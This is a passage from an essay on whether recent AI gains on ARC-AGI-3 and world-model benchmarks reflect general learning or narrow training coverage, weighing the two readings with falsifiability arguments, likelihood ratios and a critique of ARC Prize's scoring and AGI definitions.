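The exploration records give a more specific reason to think that the older models learned poorly. People restarted every environment at least once, while Claude 4 Sonnet never restarted 31 of the 43. After a restart, people tended to repeat most of their previous actions with a small change, which is a good way to isolate the effect of one action. The models' actions before and after a restart had much less in common. Models also often kept their original rules when the test contradicted them. Warrier and colleagues suggest that people use restarts as experiments, but acknowledge that they have shown only an association.

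They also built an agent with direct access to each world's program, but it still did worse than the human standard on all three types of task. For planning, it searched only ten steps ahead and considered at most ten options at a time, so its failures there were due to the limited search, not the simulator.

Claude Opus 4.6, the newest model with an AutumnBench score, scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 when that benchmark appeared. AutumnBench scores therefore exist only for models from before the large improvement of summer 2026. We can't tell from them whether Astra would detect changed rules well, and ARC-AGI-3 measures that ability only indirectly.

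### Agents that practise in a learned simulator

Other researchers build the world model first, train an agent inside it, and then test the agent in the real environment. The significance of each test depends on what changed between training and testing.

Danijar Hafner and colleagues' DreamerV3, published in *Nature* in 2025, learns a world model from its own experience and uses imagined futures to improve its policy. With the same settings throughout, it learned over 150 tasks, and it was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. Every Minecraft world has a different map, so the agent had to cope with new places, but the rules were the same as in training. Each task also required a newly trained network. In Chollet's terms, the generality was in the intelligent system, which produced a narrow skill program for each task.

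Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned Minecraft from recordings of human play and practised only inside its own simulator. It then found diamonds in the actual game in 0.7% of attempts. This was a hard test of the simulator's accuracy over thousands of actions, but again it involved no new rules. A separate experiment came closer to transfer. The world model learned from recordings of all three of the game's realms, but only those from the ordinary landscape included the keys the players had pressed. It could still predict much of what those keys would do in the other two realms.

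Google DeepMind's SIMA agents follow instructions in video games that they see on a screen. In 2024, the company reported that an agent trained on all its games but one did nearly as well on the missing game, on average, as an agent trained on that game alone. SIMA 2, from 2025, is based on the Gemini language model, and its developers also tested it in worlds that the Genie 3 simulator had just generated. Simulators are usually used to train agents, but SIMA 2 had trained mainly in ordinary games and the simulator was used to test it. The environments and their appearance were new to the agents, but many three-dimensional games share controls and conventions, and a person told the agents what to do.

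Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), built on LeCun's design, was tested on physical robot arms. It learned from over a million hours of video and then from less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings. In two laboratories that had supplied none of those recordings, it planned how to pick up objects and put them down, and succeeded in 65 to 80% of attempts. The rooms and objects were new, but gravity and the arm's controls were the same as in training. The researchers gave it each goal as a picture, and the robot's accuracy depended on the camera's position.

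These tests show that a learned simulator can be useful outside the recordings it was trained on. Except for the SIMA tests, they change the scene but keep the same rules, so they are weaker evidence of transfer than ARC-AGI-3.

*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes OneLife, a system that tries to learn the rules of a more hostile environment. It gets a single unguided run in a survival game with zombies that move partly at random. A language model proposes many small laws as computer code, each with a condition and an effect. The system then weights each law by how well it predicts what happened.

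OneLife predicts what will happen in a game by combining the forecasts of several laws, giving less weight to those that predict badly. Suppose one law gives a zombie an 80% chance of stepping towards the player and a 20% chance of stepping away, while another gives 40% and 60%. If both laws have a weight of 1, OneLife multiplies their forecasts to get 0.32 and 0.12, or a 73% chance of a step towards the player. If the second law predicts badly, its weight falls towards zero and the forecast returns to 80%. OneLife did better than a strong earlier method in 16 of 23 situations, and its simulations correctly showed which of several strategies was better. However, it receives the state of the game as text with labels such as "zombie", and a language model has already learned how zombies behave in games. ARC-AGI-3 leaves out names so that models can't rely on such knowledge.

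### General ability or skill at a class of games

A model could work out the rules of an unknown game in a few moves using a skill narrower than general intelligence. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of generated games that use 40 mechanics, such as doors, switches and rotating tiles, and each hidden game combines four of them. There are 91,390 possible combinations, so the hidden game is almost certainly new. But the model already knows the mechanics from training and only has to identify which four the game uses. If each action rules out three quarters of the remaining combinations, it can do this in nine actions.

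The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with the older puzzles, whether or not anyone intended it. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or of colours, and correctly wrote in its reasoning that 3 stood for green and 6 for magenta. Kamradt says the foundation asks developers whether they have trained on its tests, but its account of Astra's results doesn't include an answer from OpenAI.

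The best evidence for the narrower explanation concerns Claude Opus 5. It scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, about twenty times the 1.5% that Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this with Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzle games, on which Opus 5 improved far less. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on games of a particular kind, although Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. Kang and colleagues' video models likewise did better with new combinations than with new speeds.

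People also bring knowledge of walls, switches and keys to a new game, so relying on it doesn't disqualify a model. Astra had to infer the goal as well, and did so in nearly all of 55 hidden games whose designers tried to make them different from each other and from existing games. This is strong evidence that a model can do more than reproduce the environments it trained on. It is much weaker evidence about other kinds of environment, and if a model had results like Opus 5's on Witness, that would be a reason to expect it to do worse in them.

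ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence, because the games have a narrow format, fixed goals and no randomness. The lack of randomness makes it easier to learn in a few moves, since a player who presses a key once knows what it will do in that situation. A robot would need about fifty attempts to tell, with 95% accuracy, whether it is on a floor where "move right" works 80% of the time or one where it works 60% of the time. Randomness alone may not be the obstacle, since the older models on AutumnBench did better in its random worlds than in its deterministic ones. But a player in a random world also has to judge how much evidence is enough, which ARC-AGI-3 does not test.

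## What observations would count against each reading

The general-intelligence reading predicts Astra's success at unfamiliar games, but a defender of the simulator reading can attribute that success to training on similar games. If both sides can explain any result once they have seen it, no experiment will settle the dispute. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, found this fault in the *scaling hypothesis*, which holds that models gain cognitive ability as developers use more computing power to train them.

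### The scaling hypothesis

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin split the hypothesis into a weak and a strong version. The weak version concerns only a model's prediction error on data held back from training:

error = a × C^(−k)

where C is the computing power spent on training, a is a constant, and k lies between 0.07 and 0.35 for tasks such as image recognition and language. Each doubling of C therefore lowers the error by between 5% and 22%. Evidence could easily refute this, because the error might stop falling, as sceptics have often expected. Engineers rely on the formula when they choose a model's size before a large training run. But Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider it uninteresting on its own, because a fall in prediction error would matter little if it had no connection with what models can do.

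The strong version claims that new abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably as prediction error falls. Nobody can refute this until someone says which abilities will appear and when. If a larger model learns to prove theorems, supporters can count that as a success, and if it doesn't, they can wait for a still larger one.

The usual case for the strong version is the argument from compression, that a good enough predictor has to learn the process behind its data. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin accept that the Othello experiments support part of this, but add that researchers have done little to measure whether networks that predict well have learned simpler rules. Counting parameters doesn't show how simple a rule is, because the formula sin(ωx), which has only one parameter, can produce any pattern of positive and negative values on suitably chosen points.

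Sudden gains can also come from how researchers score answers. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues found that apparent jumps in arithmetic disappeared when they measured how far an answer was from the correct one, instead of counting only perfect answers. If a model's accuracy per digit rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, its chance of getting a whole five-digit answer right goes from 3% to 17% to 59%.

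The ARC-AGI-3 score has the same property, because it squares the ratio of human actions to the model's actions. If a model goes from taking four times as many actions as a human to twice as many, and then to the same number, its score rises from 6% to 25% to 100%. The formula may therefore explain some of the steep rise in 2026, but probably not all of it, because ARC Prize describes results in individual games as nearly all-or-nothing. Once a leading model has worked out a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

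### Forecasts that name an ability

Some forecasts made since 2024 come closer to what Rushing and Gomez-Lavin ask for. In July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, Alberto wrote that if the line on the chart were extended, the test would be saturated by the end of the year. His forecast named a test and a deadline, and Astra scored 99.9% within two months. But Alberto presented it as the kind of extrapolation AI enthusiasts like to make, and the line rested mainly on one jump, from GPT-5.5's 0.43% three months earlier. He also didn't say which harness would count, and Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness would not have been enough to saturate the test.

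Even a perfect forecast of this kind would not confirm the strong scaling hypothesis, because it extrapolates from test scores without relating them to prediction error. An example of a forecast that would test this connection is that models will master such games once their error on a fixed collection of text falls below a certain value.

Other forecasts vary in how easily they could be proved wrong. Lukas Donkers's forecast that only a completely new paradigm would saturate the test was specific enough to be proved wrong. Demis Hassabis's view that AGI is possible within five years includes a date but no test for whether AGI has arrived. On the day of Astra's release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that he expected "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world. He was almost certain to be right, since any system will have some. His suggestion that Astra would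 do best in fields where its answers can be verified is more useful, because researchers could compare its success rates in those fields with its success rates in others.

### When every success counts as simulation

The simulator reading can become just as hard to refute. If a model proved a new theorem, repaired an unfamiliar engine and learned a game nobody had played before, a defender could say that it simulated a mathematician, a mechanic and a good player. But if simulating a good player includes learning any new game as fast as a good player would, the simulator reading no longer rules out anything that the general-intelligence reading predicts, and the two sides disagree only about words.

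The simulator reading rules out some results if its defenders say, before the test, how far the training extends. They might say that it covers 40 game mechanics, all grid games, or everything people have written about. That last range covers almost any test anyone could devise, so it rules out almost nothing. If a defender predicts that a model will fail at games with random events because its training included none, success at those games would count against the reading.

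Defenders of the general-intelligence reading can also explain away a model's failure by blaming the harness or the prompt, or by saying that the model does not yet predict well enough. These explanations are sometimes right, but they deserve credit only if they lead to a new test. OpenAI's complaint about the harness used for GPT-5.6 Sol was a good defence because it led to a prediction that OpenAI could test.

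### What each reading predicts

Both readings become testable once their defenders agree what the training covered and how much experience the model will get in a new environment.

| Observation | Prediction of the general-intelligence reading | Prediction of the simulator reading |
|---|---|---|
| Lower error in the trained domain | The error falls | The error falls |
| Success after the rules change | Success drops, then recovers after a little experience | Success drops and stays low until developers train the model on the new rules |
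| Success with a new goal | The model succeeds in familiar and unfamiliar environments | The model succeeds at most in familiar environments |
| Learning from few actions | The model needs about as few as a person, even in an unfamiliar kind of environment | The model needs few only where the environment combines familiar parts |
| Coherent answers under intervention | Forecasts agree with each other and change correctly, even for interventions absent from the training | Forecasts of new interventions follow whatever usually went together in the training data |

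Lower error in the trained domain can't count against either reading, though companies and researchers often report it. Success with a new goal is also weak evidence if the environment is familiar. A taxi driver with a good map of Manhattan can reach an unfamiliar address there without being able to navigate Tokyo.

Changing the rules distinguishes the readings better, provided that training did not cover the new rules. Detour tests have the same requirement. The new rules must also change the best action, because otherwise a model that ignores them will look as if it had adapted.

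To test interventions, researchers could use the earlier example of the shop that raises its prices before busy holidays. They could ask a model what would happen if the shop raised prices in a quiet week. If the model forecasts a fall in sales, and its forecasts for several price rises are consistent with each other, it has probably learned something about how prices affect sales. For models that take no actions, researchers can use the inductive bias probe to check whether new answers depend on the true state.

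### The evidence as likelihood ratios

A general system will sometimes fail at a new task, as people do, and a narrow one will sometimes succeed. Each observation therefore changes the odds between the readings without settling the matter:

new odds = old odds × P(observation | general-intelligence reading) / P(observation | simulator reading)

The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. The odds compare the claim that a given improvement in a model extends beyond its training with the claim that it does not. The probabilities in this table are illustrative, not measured.

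| Observation | Probability under the general-intelligence reading | Probability under the simulator reading | Likelihood ratio | Odds, starting from 1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower error in the trained domain | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Quick mastery of an unseen game | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 4 to 1 |
| Failure at the same game | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/4 | 1 to 4 |

A neutral observer who started at odds of 1 to 1 would reach 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. A sceptic who started at 1 to 9 would reach 4 to 9, or about 31%. They still disagree, but both should multiply their odds by four.

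Defenders of the simulator reading who redescribe a success as something a simulator would achieve can no longer cite similar failures as support. Suppose that after the model masters the game, a defender says that a good simulator would have done so with a probability of 0.8, the same as under the general intelligence reading. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the success no longer counts against the simulator reading. But the probability of failure is now 0.2 under both readings, so failures at such games don't favor either one.

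If the model masters a second game from the same set, it is tempting to multiply by four again and arrive at 16 to 1. That would be correct only if the results were independent. Under the simulator reading, both successes may have the same cause, namely that the training happened to cover this kind of game. Suppose the chance of this is 20%. With such training the model masters each game with a probability of 0.8, and without it with a probability of 0.05. Under the simulator reading,

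P(first game) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20

P(both games) = 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.13

Under the general-intelligence reading, the model has a 0.8 probability of mastering each game, so its chance of mastering both is 0.64. The ratio for the two games together is 0.64 / 0.13, or about 4.9, so the second game multiplies the odds by only 1.2. Further games of the same kind can never raise the odds above 5 to 1, because they can't rule out the one-in-five chance that the training covered them all.

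A game from an unrelated set would add much more evidence. If training's coverage of that game is independent of its coverage of the first, success multiplies the odds by four again, to almost 20 to 1. Testers therefore learn more from a few very different kinds of environment than from many games of one kind. ARC Prize's games differ in their mechanics but all share a grid, a few keys and fixed rules.

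Information about a model's training matters as much as further results. If the chance of coverage were estimated at 50% instead of 20%, the limit would fall to 2 to 1. Claude Opus 5's uneven results on private puzzle games are a reason to assume a higher chance of coverage for that model.

### Testing the predictor and the planner separately

An agent's success in an unseen environment doesn't show whether better prediction or better planning produced it. To find out, researchers could build agents that combine either an old or a new predictor with either an old or a new planner. They would test these agents in environments the predictors trained on and in unseen environments with different rules. Every agent would get the same small number of actions, perhaps fifty, to learn about each unseen environment before the test.

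The researchers would first keep the old planner and replace the predictor, then keep the old predictor and replace the planner. These success rates are invented and show three ways the experiment might turn out:

| Predictor | Planner | Trained environments | Unseen environments, outcome A | Unseen environments, outcome B | Unseen environments, outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
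| New | Old | 70% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Old | New | 65% | 20% | 35% | 35% |
| New | New | 85% | 20% | 60% | 35% |

Outcome A would refute the general-intelligence reading of both improvements, since they help only in the environments used for training. Outcome B would refute the simulator reading of both. Outcome C would refute the general-intelligence reading of the improvement in prediction and the simulator reading of the improvement in planning, since only the improvement in planning carries over to new environments.

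Success rates alone could mislead, so the researchers should also measure forecast error in the unseen environments. If the new predictor forecasts better there but the agent does no better, the old planner may be failing to use the improved forecasts. Giving the planner an exact copy of each environment would test this. Most of the older language models that Qian and colleagues tested gained nothing from such a copy. A new planner can also make the agent perform worse by seeking out options that a flawed predictor overrates, which could hide a real improvement in planning.

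AlphaZero's training partly matches this experiment. Its planning improved while its simulator stayed perfect, but it played only the game it had trained on. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models* (2026) comes closer. It tests whether a coding agent needs a world model it can run as a program by comparing four versions of the agent on ARC-AGI-3, each with the same two language models. *Schema* (2026) also varies the design of its agent, which writes programs to describe unknown environments. It does this on ten of the ARC-AGI-3 games, which have 75 levels in total.

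Both use the public games. *ARC-AGI-3* rejects scores on those games as a measure of progress towards AGI, because developers can study them beforehand. To show this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves. A decisive experiment would need hidden games and at least one set of environments that look nothing like ARC-AGI-3.

The experiment would also need agents whose parts for predicting and choosing can be separated. In a language model, the same network does both, so researchers can only approximate the experiment by adding an external simulator or search program.

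### ARC Prize and the moved threshold

When Astra saturated ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. To head off the charge that it was moving the threshold after a machine had crossed it, ARC Prize said it had made the same point at launch. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) does not include this warning, but Donkers gave it in his interview with Push to Talk, when every model still scored below 1%. He said that a saturated test would not mean we have AGI, but that an unsolved one meant we could be confident we don't.

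Donkers treats success on the test as necessary for AGI but not sufficient. Passing therefore can't prove that a system is general, but it is still evidence, because a general system would pass and a narrow one might not. François Chollet seems to have accepted this in the spring when, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, he said that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI.

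ARC Prize said earlier, on its preview page for *ARC-AGI-3*, that people could "declare the arrival of AGI" once a system matched humans' learning efficiency, and it defined AGI the same way elsewhere. In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equated learning efficiency with the number of actions a player needs. Together, these statements suggest that Astra is AGI, since it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

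By April, ARC Prize's technical paper defined AGI as the ability to acquire *any* skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Fifty-five puzzle games are a small sample of those skills. This definition came months before Astra, so ARC Prize didn't move its threshold in September. But readers who relied on the shorter definition have a fair complaint.

ARC Prize also uses a definition of AGI under which new tests are expected. In Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, AGI is reached when people can no longer come up with problems that humans can solve and AI cannot, so replacing each saturated test with a harder one continues the same search. But the search has no agreed end, and a single odd puzzle could keep a system that does everything else from counting as AGI. Someone would have to specify how long and how widely people must search before giving up.

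The forecast that action efficiency would keep separating humans from machines failed. This concerned something ARC Prize considered central, since in August 2025 it had offered action efficiency as a way to define intelligence. ARC Prize was right to report the failure openly and call Astra a step change. It would be illegitimate to claim now that action efficiency never mattered.

The foundation is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself. Both are worth testing, but few people could pass a demanding test of either. If the new tests drop the requirement that ordinary people can solve them, a model's failure will no longer show that it is less general than a person.

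ARC Prize changed its scoring rules as well as its claims. In April 2026 it changed the baseline for each level from the second-best player to the median player. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one lucky run could set an unreasonable standard. ARC Prize also raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level would not spoil an otherwise excellent game. Suppose the second-best player needs 20 actions for a level and the median player needs 30. A model that needs 25 would have scored 64% under the old rules and would score 115% under the new ones.

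The rule change made it easier for a machine to match people, but it was legitimate. ARC Prize gave its reasons and applied the new rules to both people and machines, at a time when the leading models scored close to zero. It estimated the effect at half a percentage point, but an estimate based on such low scores is a poor guide to the effect on a model like Astra.

The change to the harness rule is more debatable. In April the foundation's paper said that the official leaderboard would use no harness, but in September ARC Prize announced that it would report Provider Adapter scores too, in the same post as the 99.9% result. That timing invites suspicion. However, ARC Prize's president, Gregory Kamradt, had already told Push to Talk that he would accept features behind a company's public interface if they did not target the test, so the revision followed a principle stated beforehand. ARC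 Prize also published both scores, and anyone who rejects the principle can use the no-harness score.

Scores are hard to compare when models are tested under different rules. Astra's 99.9% was widely reported beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the figures came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

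### Whether tests for people work for models

A fixed threshold is of little use if the test measures one thing in people and another in models. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin discuss claims that GPT-4 has an IQ of 150 and Claude 3 an IQ of 100. They consider such scores effectively meaningless because the models' results lack the correlations that link the test to general intelligence in people.

Factor analyses of hundreds of models complicate this argument, because they found that benchmark scores correlate even more strongly across models than test scores do across people. But shared training data could produce such correlations without any common ability. So Rushing and Gomez-Lavin are right to distrust the IQ scores, though finding the missing correlations would not by itself make the scores valid.

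Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also consider theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. Researchers expect different tests of it to agree in great apes because great apes evolved having to cooperate and compete with one another. Nobody has a comparable account of what a language model's abilities are for, so it is unclear which tests ought to agree. This doesn't show that models lack intelligence, since a property can exist before anyone can measure it, as Rushing and Gomez-Lavin illustrate with the example of temperature before thermometers.

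A test is useful, whatever it measures, if success on it predicts success in other unfamiliar environments. To check this for ARC-AGI-3, researchers could compare models' scores with how quickly the same models learn invented card games or the controls of an unfamiliar machine. A weak correlation would suggest that the test measures skill at grid games.

ARC Prize avoided some of the usual problems by designing its test for both people and machines. It gave both the same short instructions and told neither that this was an ARC test. Their action counts are still hard to compare. As The Decoder notes, the count includes only moves that change the game, so a model can do any amount of calculation between moves. Thinking didn't add to people's counts either, but they had about 20 minutes per game. They earned $5 for each game they completed and nothing for saving moves, so they had a reason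 to try things quickly instead of working out the shortest solution. The human baseline may therefore overstate how many actions people need.

Selection has the opposite effect, because the baseline for a level includes only the people who completed it. All ten testers finished one of the public games, but only two of fourteen finished another, so a model is compared with only the two most successful players on that game's last level. Nobody knows how large either effect is. A model that needs half as many actions as the median player has learned the game efficiently, but it may not learn twice as efficiently as people do.

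### What registering predictions would fix

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that AI researchers follow the social sciences and register their hypotheses, experimental designs and analyses before they run a test. In this dispute, each side could also register a probability, so that neither could say afterwards that it had expected the result all along. Suppose the next leading model will play 20 hidden games with random events, and success means matching the median person's number of actions in at least half of them. Suppose also that defenders of the general-intelligence reading give success a probability of 0.7, and defenders of the simulator reading give it 0.1. Success would then multiply the odds in favor of the general-intelligence reading by seven, and failure would divide them by three.

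The registration would have to name the harness and the model's settings. Astra's score on the Standard harness varied so much with its reasoning effort that someone could get the conclusion they wanted by choosing the effort level afterwards. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's advice to use several measures, both linear and non-linear, applies here too. Publishing the plain ratio of actions alongside its square would show whether a sudden jump comes from the formula.

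The range of the training is the hardest item to register because outsiders usually can't inspect it. A company could state whether its model had practised on similar games. If it refused, the two sides could at least agree on a probability, like the 20% in the example above, before seeing the score.

Registration would not make a poor test valid. It could also show developers what to train for, so the organisers would have to publish the predictions and scoring rules but keep the games secret. Once a format becomes well known, developers can generate thousands of similar games for training, so the next registered test will need a different format.
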